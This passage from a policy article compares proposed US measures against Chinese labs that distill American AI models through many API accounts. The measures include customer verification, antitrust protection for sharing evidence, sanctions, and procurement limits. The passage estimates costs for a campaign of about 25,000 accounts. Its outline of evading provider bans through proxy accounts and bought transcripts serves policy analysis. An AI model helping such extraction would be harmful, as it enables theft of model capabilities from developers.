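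China threatened countermeasures in September, but barring American AI developers from its market would achieve little because they sell so little there. According to Just Security, restrictions on critical minerals are a more serious threat, since the United States has hardly any capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Sanctions over distillation could therefore end up hurting American manufacturers of electric motors.

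### Where each proposal would interrupt the chain

The proposals act at different points between opening an account and selling the finished model.

| Proposal | Step it would interrupt | Who else would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify customers | Opening accounts | Customers without accepted documents, small API companies |
| Antitrust protection for sharing evidence | Moving to another provider after a ban | Customers whom one company wrongly flags |
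| Sanctions on proxy operators | Buying access | Ordinary users in China, payment companies |
| Entity List | Getting chips to train the student model | American chip sellers |
| Blocking sanctions on labs | Renting chips, selling the finished model | American companies that use Chinese models |
| Limits on using the models | Selling the finished model | Government agencies and their contractors |

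Verification would raise the price of each account. If a merchant charged $20 to get a real person through the check, the almost 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's spring campaign would cost about $500,000 more. If each exchange used 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the campaign itself would cost about $700,000 at Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The check would add about 70 percent to that bill, which Alibaba could easily afford but a small lab might not. Every legitimate new customer would also have to go through the check.

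Of the policy responses, sharing evidence among AI companies would probably burden the fewest people. According to Just Security, antitrust law already allows companies to exchange narrow security information, such as signs of a fraudulent account network, but their lawyers are reluctant to rely on this without official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress wrote the protection into law the next year. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office announced a bill to help AI companies work together against such threats (*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*). Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress would have to keep any exemption narrow, because the companies sharing evidence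 about distillers should also be competing on price.

Limits on using a model come too late to stop the extraction or the training. The House committees found that American companies are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with American ones. Anyone can download such a model, adapt it and rename it, so a company may not know that a product contains one. Replacing it can take months. Zhou described American policy as a mixture of technical defenses, procurement bans and support for domestic competitors, rather than a general ban. A lab would lose some sales under a procurement ban, but other Chinese labs could still learn from any model whose weights it had released.

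Legal measures would be especially hard to apply to a lab that buys recorded conversations with a model, because the lab needs no account with the model's provider. H.R. 8283 defines an attack by how someone queries a model, so it is unclear whether buying the transcripts afterward would count as one.
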